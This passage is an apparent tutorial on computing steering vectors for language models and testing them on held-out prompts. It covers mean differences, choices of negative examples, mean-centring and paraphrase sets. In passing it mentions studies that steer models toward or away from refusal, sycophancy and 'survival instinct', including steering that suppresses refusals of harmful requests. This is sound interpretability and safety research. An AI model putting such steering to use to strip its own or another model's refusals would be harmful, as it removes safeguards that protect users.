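# Testing steering vectors on held-out prompts: negative examples, paraphrase sets and projections

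## What a steering vector is and what a held-out test can show

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state as it runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. The behaviour may be refusing a request, flattering the user, or preferring a small reward today to a larger one next week. Adding the vector does not change the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. The usual way to make a steering vector takes little computation. Researchers run the model on prompts that show the behaviour and on prompts that do not, average its internal state over each group, and subtract one average from the other. They also use the vector for measurement, by calculating how far a new internal state lies along it.

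### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of fixed length and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which many steering studies use, has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer with 4,096 numbers. These numbers are the token's activation at that layer.

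Inside a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given token and layer as the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer.

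An activation is identified by its layer and token position. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording at the last token. It is easy to get the position wrong in code. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), extraction at a fixed index often picked up padding (filler that brings prompts to equal length) or the end-of-sequence token, so the researchers had to target the closing parenthesis of the multiple-choice answer instead. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the code still produces a vector from padding tokens, without an error.

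### From one contrast pair to hundreds

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about myopic reward, the preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. The question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after one week and (B) 10 dollars now. Braun makes two prompts from it that differ only in the answer letter filled in at the end. The positive prompt, which shows the behaviour, ends in B, and the negative prompt ends in A. Braun runs the model once on each prompt and saves the residual stream after layer 13 at the position of the answer letter, which gives two activations, $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$. Their difference is a rough first estimate of what changes inside the model when the filled-in answer is the immediate reward.

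In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe Activation Addition, which needs only one such pair. They subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the residual stream of a new prompt. The method can work very well for topics. In the small model GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of texts about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

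The two prompts in a single pair never differ in the behaviour alone. Braun's two prompts also differ in the letter. In an invented example with two coordinates instead of 4,096, the first coordinate tracks "reward now" and the second tracks "letter B rather than A". For a question whose myopic answer is B, suppose $a^{+} = (3, 2)$ and $a^{-} = (1, -2)$. The difference is $(2, 4)$, which mostly reflects the letter. For a second question, whose myopic answer is A, suppose $a^{+} = (4, -2)$ and $a^{-} = (2, 2)$, so the difference is $(2, -4)$. Averaging the two differences gives $(2, 0)$, which cancels the letter component and keeps the "reward now" component.

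Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, do this with between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Later papers often cite the same work by its conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). For $N$ pairs, the steering vector at a chosen layer is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right) = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

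where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the mean activations on the positive and the negative prompts. The two forms are equal, so the pairing makes no difference to the vector once the prompts are fixed. It helps only by keeping the two groups alike in everything else. To steer, the researcher replaces the activation at that layer:

$$a \to a + \lambda v.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the multiplier. With the invented vector above, $\lambda = 1.5$ moves an activation of $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 1)$. A negative $\lambda$ moves it in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues add the scaled vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They first rescale the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, so a multiplier of 1 in their work may move activations by a different amount than a multiplier of 1 elsewhere.

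Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the single vector $v$ that, when added to each negative activation, minimises the average squared distance to its positive partner. That average is the sum of the scatter of the individual differences, which does not depend on $v$, and the squared distance from $v$ to the mean difference, which is zero when $v$ is the mean difference. The result concerns only the average distance between activations. Im and Li point out that it guarantees nothing for any individual prompt, and it does not cover what the model will write.

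### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

People make two claims about a steering vector $v$. The first is that it detects a behaviour, meaning that activations from text that shows the behaviour lie further along $v$ than activations from text that does not. How far an activation lies along $v$ is called its projection. The second claim is that adding $v$ to the model's activations causes the behaviour.

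Panickssery and colleagues make both claims. For detection, they compared the vector with the activation at every token of a few replies. In a reply about cake, the words "just a small one now" had a positive component along the myopia vector, and the tokens about having the cake later had a negative one. This evidence is suggestive, but they present only coloured transcripts and a remark that the values match intuition, and they give no error rate. Their evidence for causation is much better. On 50 multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the myopic answer an average probability of 0.49 unsteered, 0.66 with a multiplier of 1, and 0.44 with a multiplier of −1. In the 7B model, however, adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 did not raise the probability, which went from 0.75 to 0.73, though subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.40.

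Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a direction that detects a concept well also steers well, using three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a graded series of directions, from the plain mean difference to a direction that corrects for how widely activations scatter within each class, and scored each one as a detector and as a steering vector. The detection score was the probability that a random example with the concept projects higher on the direction than a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could score higher just because it was applied more strongly.

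The best detectors scored 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best detecting directions were.

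Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the positive and negative means differ by 2 units on each of two axes, while individual activations have a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 3 on the second. A detector should rely almost entirely on the first axis, because the wide scatter on the second makes it a poor guide to any single example. But the model may well respond to changes along both axes, and a vector that ignores the second leaves out half of the shift between the means.

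Other experiments find the same gap by different routes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts detectors to directions with a large effect on later computation; steering improved substantially, while median detection accuracy slipped only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted detectors had evidently leaned in part on directions that do little to the model's later computation, and dropping those directions cost only a little accuracy. A harsher case comes from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which covers 11,556 generations. There a direction that predicted which type of behaviour a model's reasoning would show, added at strengths from −10 to 10, did no better at changing the type than random directions did. (One of the three types had too few examples to judge.)

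*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, requires an intervention, not just detection, before concluding that a model uses a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts that successful steering identifies a way to change behaviour, but the vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work as well. Adding $v$ can therefore test whether it makes the model more honest, but showing that the model represents honesty as $v$ requires more evidence.

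### Construction, validation and held-out prompts

Construction prompts are the positive and negative prompts from which the researcher computes the vector. Neither claim can rest on them.

For detection, the problem is one line of algebra. The gap between the mean projections of the positive and the negative construction prompts, measured along the direction of $v$, is

$$\frac{(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert} = \lVert v\rVert,$$

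and a length is never negative. Shuffle the labels at random, recompute the vector, and the "positives" will still project higher on average than the "negatives". With 4,096 numbers per activation and a few hundred prompts, a vector has plenty of room to fit accidents of those particular prompts. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) computes a separation score from the construction activations at every layer, with the aim of searching fewer settings. That is a reasonable use, since the score costs no extra runs of the model. As evidence of detection on new text it would be close to worthless.

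Testing on construction prompts exaggerates the effect of steering in another way. If the vector comes from one pair, then $a^{-} + v = a^{+}$ exactly, so steering with a multiplier of 1 just replaces the negative prompt's activation with the positive prompt's. With 250 pairs, each question contributes only 1/250 of the vector, but the average still retains whatever those questions share, including their topic and phrasing. The construction prompts also already contain the answer, so Braun's test prompts stop at the opening parenthesis, before the letter, and the test measures which letter the model is likely to produce next.

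A held-out test requires more than keeping some prompts out of the average, because the researcher also has to choose the vector's layer, token position and multiplier. A researcher who tries 32 layers and keeps the best one has fitted that choice to the prompts used for the comparison. Validation prompts are used only to choose these settings. Strictly speaking, held-out prompts are those the researcher has used neither to compute the vector nor to choose its settings.

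Published work does not always use "held-out" in the strict sense. Panickssery and colleagues built the myopic-reward vector from 950 questions and kept back 50, but they used those 50 both to sweep over layers and to report steering results. By the definitions above, the 50 are validation prompts. The resulting bias is probably small, because all seven behaviours responded most at similar layers, around layer 13 in the 7B model, and luck on separate sets of 50 questions would be unlikely to produce such agreement. However, readers cannot work out the size of the bias from the published numbers.

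Im and Li are stricter about the multiplier, which they choose from six values on a validation set before reporting results on a held-out test set. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also chooses layers and strength using only validation questions, and repeats the whole selection over five random splits. It finds that activations from the last token of the prompt make better vectors than an average over the answer. For Llama, the advantage on unseen questions was 0.198 in steering success, with an uncertainty interval from 0.147 to 0.249, so the result did not depend on choosing settings by their test scores.

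Braun uses 250 questions to construct the vector and 500 others to test it, with no overlap. Layer 13 comes from earlier work rather than a search, but that work drew on the same public datasets, so the choice of layer is slightly less separate from the test data. All 750 questions come from one dataset and share one format, so the test covers new questions of a familiar kind, as Braun says. Testing whether the vector still works when the wording changes requires differently worded prompts.

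### The order of the work

The steps below depend on one another, and most of the ways to fool oneself come from doing them out of order.

1. Choose the negative examples, the prompts whose mean activation the formula subtracts. A different set of negatives gives a different vector even when the positives stay the same.
2. Write paraphrase sets, meaning several wordings of the same instruction or question, and divide them among construction, validation and held-out prompts before computing anything.
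3. Compute the vector, choose the layer, token position and multiplier on the validation prompts, and freeze all of it. If a disappointing held-out result later sends the researcher back to change a setting, those held-out prompts have become validation prompts, and the test needs new ones.
4. Project the held-out activations onto the frozen vector. This tests detection.
5. Compute the same separation score on the construction prompts and compare. A large drop from construction to held-out prompts is the sign of overfitting.
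6. Add the vector on held-out prompts at several multipliers and measure what the model does. This tests causation, and it calls for a look at individual prompts as well as the mean, because a vector that works on average can push some prompts the wrong way.
7. Report the detection and steering results separately, each with its uncertainty, along with the number of prompts of each kind and every setting tried.

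## Choosing the negative examples

In the formula $v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, the negative examples influence the vector as much as the positive ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share on average and leaves whatever differs, including differences unrelated to the behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and the way the prompt frames the task. The negative examples are also called the negative anchor, and their mean is the point from which the vector starts.

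Researchers have used at least five kinds of negatives: prompts that show the opposite behaviour, the same prompts without the instruction that produces the behaviour, near-misses that differ from the positives in little besides the behaviour, an average over ordinary text or many other concepts, and unrelated text. These kinds can overlap. In Braun's myopia pairs, the negative shows the opposite behaviour and is also a near-miss, since only the answer letter changes.

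### One set of positives, four vectors

An invented example with three coordinates shows how much the choice of negative examples can matter. The first coordinate tracks the behaviour, here flattery, the second tracks whether the prompt contains an instruction about style, and the third tracks the topic. The positive prompts tell the model to flatter the user, and their activations average $(3, 2, 0)$.

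Here are four possible sets of negative examples for a flattery vector. The opposite prompts include an instruction to be harsh. The neutral prompts contain the same requests with no instruction about style. The near-misses include an instruction to be brief, which concerns style but not flattery. The unrelated prompts come from another collection, on other topics and without instructions.

| Negative examples | Mean activation | Vector | Gap on its own prompts | Gap on the common test |
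|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite behaviour | (−3, 2, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| No instruction | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| Near-miss | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| Unrelated text | (0, 0, 4) | (3, 2, −4) | 5.39 | 3.34 |

The gap on a vector's own prompts equals the vector's length, for the reason given earlier. The common test uses new pairs that differ only in the behaviour, +3 against −3, so the two activations in each pair differ by $(6, 0, 0)$. The gap along a vector is the component of that difference in the vector's direction. It is $6 \times 3 / 3.61 = 4.99$ for the vector built with neutral negatives and $6 \times 3 / 5.39 = 3.34$ for the one built with unrelated negatives.

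On their own prompts, the unrelated negatives have a much larger gap than the neutral ones (5.39 against 3.61), but on the common test their gap is smaller. The near-misses have the smallest gap on their own prompts and tie for the largest on the common test. Much of the separation between negatives and positives on their own prompts is by topic, and a researcher who picked negatives by that separation would rank unrelated text second and near-misses last.

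### The opposite behaviour

Anything the two sides share cancels, including the presence of an instruction if both contain one. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) builds vectors for personality traits this way, from 200 pairs of sentences per trait. In each pair, one sentence shows the high pole of a trait such as conscientiousness and the other shows the low pole, and the two match in length, topic and sentence structure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Both sides of a pair use the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it, so the template's wording largely cancels too.

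*C-ΔΘ* (2026) matches topics by combining each of 100 harmless instructions with each of 100 refusal templates and each of 100 compliance templates, which makes 10,000 prompts on each side. Every instruction appears equally often among the positives and the negatives. The figure of 10,000 slightly overstates the dataset's variety, because it contains only 100 ways of refusing and 100 ways of complying. If most of the refusals open with an apology and the compliant replies do not, the vector will contain an apology component, and adding more instructions will not remove it.

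Subtracting the opposite also makes it harder to know what the vector contains. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a forum post by ojorgensen (2023), examines the "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues. If the activation on "Love" is a love feature plus an offset that all activations share, and the activation on "Hate" is a hate feature plus the same offset, the subtraction leaves love minus hate. This is just a longer love vector if hate is negative love. But if they are two separate features, the vector adds love and removes hate, and an experimenter who sees kinder text cannot tell which change produced it.

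The choice of negative examples also matters when someone reverses a vector. For personas low in a trait, *Persona Non Grata* flips the sign of the high-trait vector. That is reasonable for a vector whose negative examples showed the low end of the trait. It would be harder to justify with neutral examples, since a "careful minus ordinary" vector is computed without any careless text.

Using opposites as negatives also makes the vector start from the unwanted behaviour instead of from ordinary behaviour. In the example, adding $(6, 0, 0)$ moves a harsh prompt from −3 to 3, the average for the positives, but it moves an ordinary prompt from 0 to 6, twice that average. A multiplier of 0.5 would therefore suit ordinary prompts better. Opposites make most sense for behaviours with two clear poles, such as refusing and complying, and for prompts on which the model would otherwise show the unwanted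 behaviour.

### The same prompt without the instruction

Many behaviours have no obvious opposite, but the negative example can nearly always be the same prompt without the instruction. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) uses a standard formal proof prompt as the negative and adds an explicit natural-language argument to it for the positive. Both prompts contain the theorem and the proof format, so these mostly cancel in the subtraction.

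*SAIF* (2025) also compares each input with and without an instruction, such as one to translate, but it uses features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each input, the method records which features are active with the instruction and which are active without it. It then builds the vector from the features that respond most consistently across inputs.

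The consistency test filters out accidents of particular inputs, but it doesn't remove the difference built into this kind of negative, which is that only the positives have an instruction and some extra tokens. A feature that merely marks the presence of an instruction would therefore get a perfect score.

In the three-coordinate example, the instruction accounts for 4/13 of the squared length of $(3, 2, 0)$, or 31%. This can make detection unreliable, because the vector can rank a prompt with no flattery above a mildly flattering one. A prompt that tells the model to be brief, with no flattery, is at $(0, 2, 0)$ and projects 1.11 along the vector, while a mildly flattering prompt without any instruction, at $(1, 0, 0)$, projects only 0.83.

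An instruction component in the vector matters a good deal to someone who wants to claim that the vector detects flattery. It may not matter, and may even help, if the goal is only to reproduce the effect of an instruction without using tokens on it. An easy fix is to turn the negatives into near-misses by giving them an instruction of about the same length on a different subject.

### Matched near-misses

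A near-miss lacks the behaviour but otherwise matches the positive prompt as closely as possible. Several methods produce one with little effort. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) pairs a question with an incorrect answer, or picks a semantically similar response from a pool of candidates. For some tasks, it uses a dataset that already contains a preferred and a poorer response to the same prompt.

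Wang and colleagues take the most systematic approach to near-misses. They want vectors that swap one word for a related one, such as "bank" for "treasury", but a single word has no natural pair of opposite replies. So they borrow from Hangman and have each prompt ask the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The positive prompt might list "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank", and the negative prompt "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same area of meaning, so the difference between them should come from the remaining clues.

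For each pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists, and four filters cut them down to about 130:

1. A rule-based filter drops pairs in which a clue gives the word away, is nearly a synonym of it or is too generic to help, and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. A second call to GPT-4o checks, among other things, that the shared clues really fit both words.
3. A simple classifier tries to tell positive from negative lists by the model's own activations. If it scores below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, Wang and colleagues drop the pair.
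4. A final pass merges near-duplicates, so that one idea repeated many times does not count as many examples.

One experiment tested steering vectors for 15 target words on unfinished sentences. Some sentences led naturally to the target word, some to the related source word, and some to neither. GPT-4o rated the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rating averaged 1.28 for sentences that led to the target word, 0.66 for those that led to the source word, and 0.18 for unrelated ones. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model, increased by only 0.08 on unrelated sentences.

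For comparison, they made a vector without prompts by subtracting the model's input embedding of the source word from that of the target word. They scaled it to the length of the Hangman vector and added it at the same layer with the same multiplier. It scored 0.43 on sentences leading to the target word and raised perplexity by 1.42 on unrelated sentences. Length therefore cannot explain the gap between the two vectors' results. But this compares prompts with bare word embeddings, which is quite different from comparing near-misses with looser negatives.

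Wang and colleagues compared two ways of building steering vectors on two behaviours, refusal and honesty. They made one set from clue lists, which set "refusal" against "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and "honest" against "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". They made the other from the multiple-choice questions of Panickssery and colleagues. On harmful requests, the refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66 with the clue lists and to 1.36 with the multiple-choice questions. The difference between the methods was proportionally larger on harmless requests, such as a request to draft a resignation letter, where a refusal is a mistake. The score on these rose from 0.08 to 0.28 with the clue lists and to 0.58 with the multiple-choice questions. The pattern was much the same for honesty.

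This is decent evidence for the method as a whole. It is weaker evidence for near-misses in particular, because the positives, the negatives and the format all changed together, and Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary.

One drawback of using near-misses as negatives is narrow coverage. A vector built against "treasury" reliably changed "treasury" to "bank", but where the model would otherwise have written "lender" or "branch", steering produced some other neighbouring word instead of "bank". For three of the targets, Wang and colleagues compared vectors built for the same target word from different source words, and found cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The positive clue lists also differ between these vectors, so the negatives do not account for all of the difference.

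Averaging over several source words helps, probably because it shrinks the parts of the vectors that they don't share. Suppose five vectors of equal length each consist of a common part and a private part, all at right angles to one another, and each pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.35. The common part then makes up 35% of each vector's squared length. Averaging keeps the common part unchanged and cuts the squared length of the private parts to a fifth, so the common part's share rises to $0.35/(0.35 + 0.13)$, about 73%. In the experiment, averaging five vectors raised the score on sentences leading to the target word from 1.28 to 1.46. The average also scored 0.59 on sentences leading to related words that weren't used to build it, compared with 0.23 on unrelated sentences.

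Near-misses also make the computed vector noisier, because the true difference is shorter and sampling error makes up more of the result. If the true difference and the error both have length 1, the computed vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true one, since the error is nearly at right angles to the true difference in thousands of dimensions. Using four times as many prompts would halve the error and raise the cosine to about 0.89. Near-misses suit claims that depend on precision, such as that a vector detects flattery and not mere politeness, if the pairs are numerous and varied enough.

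### The mean over ordinary text or many concepts

Some concepts, such as science fiction, have plenty of positive examples but no natural negatives. For such cases, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) describe a method called mean-centring in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They subtract the average activation over a sample of ordinary training text.

It works because activations do not scatter around zero. They have a large offset in common. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation on the target texts as

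$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is the behaviour's direction, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly text $i$ shows it, $b$ is the common offset and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. If the $\varepsilon_i$ average out to zero, the mean over many target texts approaches $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ the average strength. The mean over ordinary text is roughly $b$. Subtracting it leaves $\alpha f$.

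The offset $b$ can make the vectors for unrelated features look almost identical. Suppose $b$ has length 20 and two unrelated features each have length 3, all at right angles. The vectors for the two features have a cosine of $400/409$, or 0.98, before $b$ is subtracted and 0 afterwards. Jorgensen and colleagues found a very similar effect in GPT-2 XL. They averaged activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and listed the words that each average promoted most. All three lists were identical and began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After mean-centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

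The best quantitative evidence comes from function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J-6B, adding the plain average over examples of the task at layer 15 gave 29.2% accuracy across six tasks, and adding the mean-centred version gave 45.7%. Both vectors used the same positive examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of subtracting the mean. Most of the gain came from two tasks, country capitals and English-to-French translation, and centring did not help at every layer.

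A second test, on toxic comments, is harder to interpret. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue the comments and tuned each method to minimise toxicity. A centred vector from a set of loving texts beat both the uncentred version and "Love" minus "Hate". However, the centred vector used a whole dataset and "Love" minus "Hate" used only two words, so the difference between those two results may have little to do with the negatives.

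Features other than the target concept may not average out. If all the fantasy texts are short stories by ChatGPT, the average keeps that shared feature, and subtracting the mean over ordinary web text will not remove it. When ojorgensen subtracted the general mean from the sports stories, the favoured words were a jumble that included "swirling", "clenched" and "flames". After subtracting the mean over stories of various genres instead, they were "applause", "cheering", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The second subtraction removes what stories have in common as well as the offset. ojorgensen says that these examples are anecdotal and that no systematic experiment supports them.

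Averaging over many other concepts therefore cancels more than averaging over ordinary text, so long as the other concepts come in the same format. It has a practical advantage too. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) defines a steering vector as the mean for one condition minus the overall mean, and shows that the difference of two such vectors is an ordinary difference of means:

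$$(\mu_A - \mu) - (\mu_B - \mu) = \mu_A - \mu_B.$$

A researcher can store one centred mean per concept and form any contrast later.

Including the positives in the overall mean shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. If positives make up a fraction $p$ of the pool, the vector is $(1-p)$ times the difference between the mean of the positives and the mean of the rest. It is 2% shorter if the positives are one concept in 50, and 50% shorter if they are half of the pool, in which case the same multiplier shifts the activations half as far.

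*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 500 concepts, uses the same 72 negative examples for every concept. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 positive responses that include the concept. The model to be steered, a Gemma model, writes the negatives in response to a general mix of instructions (70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics). Wu and colleagues note that sharing the negatives saves money. But because different models write the positives and negatives, each of the 500 vectors may contain a component for GPT-4o-mini's style. The positives for a concept also share a genre, which the negatives do not. Using the positives from the other 499 concepts as negatives would remove the difference in authorship, but the difference in genre would remain.

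Wu and colleagues add hard negatives when evaluating the vectors, but not when building them. Hard negatives use a word connected with the concept in a different sense. On the resulting mix, the mean difference had an average detection score of 0.942, while a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. A word-count score is useful to compute for any set of negatives. If word counts separate positives from negatives nearly as well as the vector does, good separation is weak evidence that the vector captures anything beyond vocabulary.

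Mean-centring is the natural choice for concepts that have no opposite, such as a genre, a style or a task. It is also a good default when a project needs vectors for dozens of concepts.

### Unrelated text

Unrelated negatives are the easiest to collect, and it is easy to use them without noticing. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a framework for finding the side effects of steering, uses plainly harmful requests from one dataset as its examples of harmfulness and everyday instructions from another, Alpaca, as the negatives. The two groups differ in harm, but usually also in subject, vocabulary and phrasing. For hallucination, the framework uses a much closer contrast, between correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

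Steering towards harmful answers also changed nearly every other behaviour the framework measures. Siu and colleagues did not vary the negative examples, so we can't tell whether those examples caused the other changes. A model that has stopped refusing might well change in other ways even with different negatives.

Loosely matched negative examples sometimes work fine. The forum post *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* revisits a wedding vector from an earlier post about GPT-2 XL. ChatGPT proposed pairs of phrases, and GPT-3 graded whether the steered text mentioned weddings. One of the best vectors was "Wedding Planning Adventures" minus "Adventures in self-discovery", although the token-by-token subtraction looks meaningless: it subtracts the start of "Adventures" from "W" and "in" from "ing".

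A commenter on the post offered a plausible explanation. The subtraction applies to activations several layers in, not to the tokens. By then attention has moved information between positions, so one late position may hold a general sense of "wedding" while the other positions hardly matter. Nobody tested this explanation on the vector in question, but it fits the three-coordinate example, where $(3, 2, -4)$ pushes towards the behaviour and also adds a lot of movement in other directions. That extra movement does not lower the score when the only test is whether the text mentions weddings.

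The same post summed its three best vectors, each at a third of its strength, and the sum worked better than any of them alone. Each vector had its own negative phrase, so summing probably diluted the parts specific to each phrase, as in the calculation for the Hangman vectors. The size of the gain is doubtful, because the post seems to have used the same prompts to choose the three vectors and to test their sum.

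Using unrelated text as negative examples is reasonable for a quick first check of whether a topic can be steered at all, but it is a poor basis for a claim about what the vector represents.

### Comparing vectors at equal length

Changing the negatives changes a vector's length as well as its direction, and a longer vector moves activations further at the same multiplier. In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, the behaviour coordinate moves by 6 for the opposite negatives and by 3 for each of the other three. The near-miss vector $(3, 0, 0)$ points in the same direction as the opposite vector $(6, 0, 0)$, so doubling its multiplier gives the same shift. Comparing the two only at $\lambda = 1$ would make near-misses seem half as effective as opposites.

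Scaling all four vectors to length 6 removes this artefact. The behaviour coordinate then moves by 6 for the opposites and the near-misses, by 4.99 for the neutral negatives and by 3.34 for the unrelated ones. The last two move it less because part of their length lies along other coordinates. The unrelated vector moves the topic coordinate by 4.46, more than it moves the behaviour coordinate.

When *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) compares vectors from different versions of a dataset, it scales each one to the length of a baseline vector before applying the same multipliers. Otherwise, one vector might look better only because it is longer. Wu and colleagues and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* scale their vectors to length 1, which serves the same purpose but requires much larger multipliers.

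Comparing vectors at equal length can still be unfair, because a model may be far more sensitive in some directions than in others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore matched their vectors by how much each one disturbed predictions on unrelated text. Their method requires extra runs of the model, but there is no good reason to skip scaling the vectors to equal length, which takes one line of code.

The length of the difference vector may also help explain two findings that seem to conflict. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the distance between the mean activations of positives and negatives for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation to how well steering worked. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that datasets with better-separated positives and negatives were easier to steer. The distance between the means grows with any mismatch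 between the groups, including topic. Separation depends on how much individual positives and negatives overlap along the line between the means, and so on their scatter as well as that distance. This explains the conflict only partly, because a topic mismatch can improve separation too. Neither result justifies choosing negatives by how far they lie from the positives.

### Matching the negatives to the prompts that will be steered

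Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best single shift from negatives to positives by average squared distance. This holds for any pairs whose averages are finite, so the theorem doesn't determine which negatives a researcher should choose. In the example, $(3, 2, -4)$ is optimal for unrelated negatives in the same sense that $(6, 0, 0)$ is optimal for opposites.

Im and Li also added the mean-difference vector on only the test questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. The average probability of that answer fell for all seven behaviours. The drop ranged from 6.6 percentage points, for choosing one box in Newcomb's problem (a puzzle from decision theory), to 53.3 points, for survival instinct. Over all test questions, the same vector still did better than the three alternatives they tested, so the gains on the other questions must have been large.

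They attribute this to the vector's objective, which only moves negatives to positives and doesn't cover prompts that are already positive. In the example's coordinates, adding $(6, 0, 0)$ to a prompt at 3 takes it to 9, well outside anything the model produced on either set of prompts, so its behaviour there is hard to predict. One of the alternatives, a vector taken from a trained classifier, raised the probability on already-positive questions for all seven behaviours, by 1.4 to 12.4 points. It was also much shorter than the mean difference, as Im and Li point out, so the smaller shift may partly explain the result.

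The negatives should therefore look like the prompts on which the vector will be used. If a model occasionally flatters users and the aim is to make it stop, the negatives should be flattering replies and the positives ordinary candid ones. Insults written on instruction would be a strange choice for either set. If some of the prompts in use will already show the wanted behaviour, Im and Li's results are a reason to steer only the ones that don't.

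Most of this advice rests on algebra and on experiments that changed several variables at once. A direct test would keep the positive examples fixed, change only the negatives, and compare the resulting vectors at equal length on the same held-out prompts. Literature searches found no study that does this across the kinds of negatives described here. The function-vector test by Jorgensen and colleagues is the closest, but it compares one kind of subtraction with no subtraction.

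Anyone building a vector can run a small version of that test. Each new candidate reuses the positive mean, so it requires only one model run per negative prompt and one subtraction. All the candidates should then be compared on the same validation pairs, none of which were used to build them. Those pairs should include near-misses even if the construction prompts did not, because a vector that mostly tracks topic or the presence of an instruction can still score well on easy pairs. The pairs should also use more than one wording. Otherwise, the best-scoring vector may be the one whose negatives happened to share the test's phrasing.

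## Writing paraphrases and dividing them between construction and test

A steering vector built from a single instruction captures both the intended behaviour and the effect of the instruction's particular wording on the model's activations. Adding more questions doesn't remove the effect of the wording, because the same words come before every question. The remedy is to write a set of paraphrases, called a paraphrase set or paraphrase panel, then build the vector from some of them and keep the rest for testing.

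### What to vary

Here is the start of an invented set for the flattery vector, with candid replies as the negatives.

| What changes | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | Flatter the user in your reply. | Be candid with the user in your reply. |
| Vocabulary | Butter up the person you are answering. | Be frank with the person you are answering. |
| Sentence form | What this reply should do is flatter the user. | What this reply should do is be candid with the user. |
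| Length | You will see a request. Read it, then write a reply that flatters the user. | You will see a request. Read it, then write a reply that is candid with the user. |
| Placement | The first sentence, moved to the system message | The first sentence, moved to the system message |
| Answer format | The first sentence, before a question with options (A) and (B) | The first sentence, before a question with options (A) and (B) |

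The system message is the standing instruction that a developer puts before the conversation. A vector built only from instructions in the user's message may partly reflect where the instruction appeared.

Every row changes the positive and negative prompts in the same way, so the change cancels in the subtraction. It helps to write each paraphrase as a template with one gap, then fill the gap once for the positive and once for the negative.

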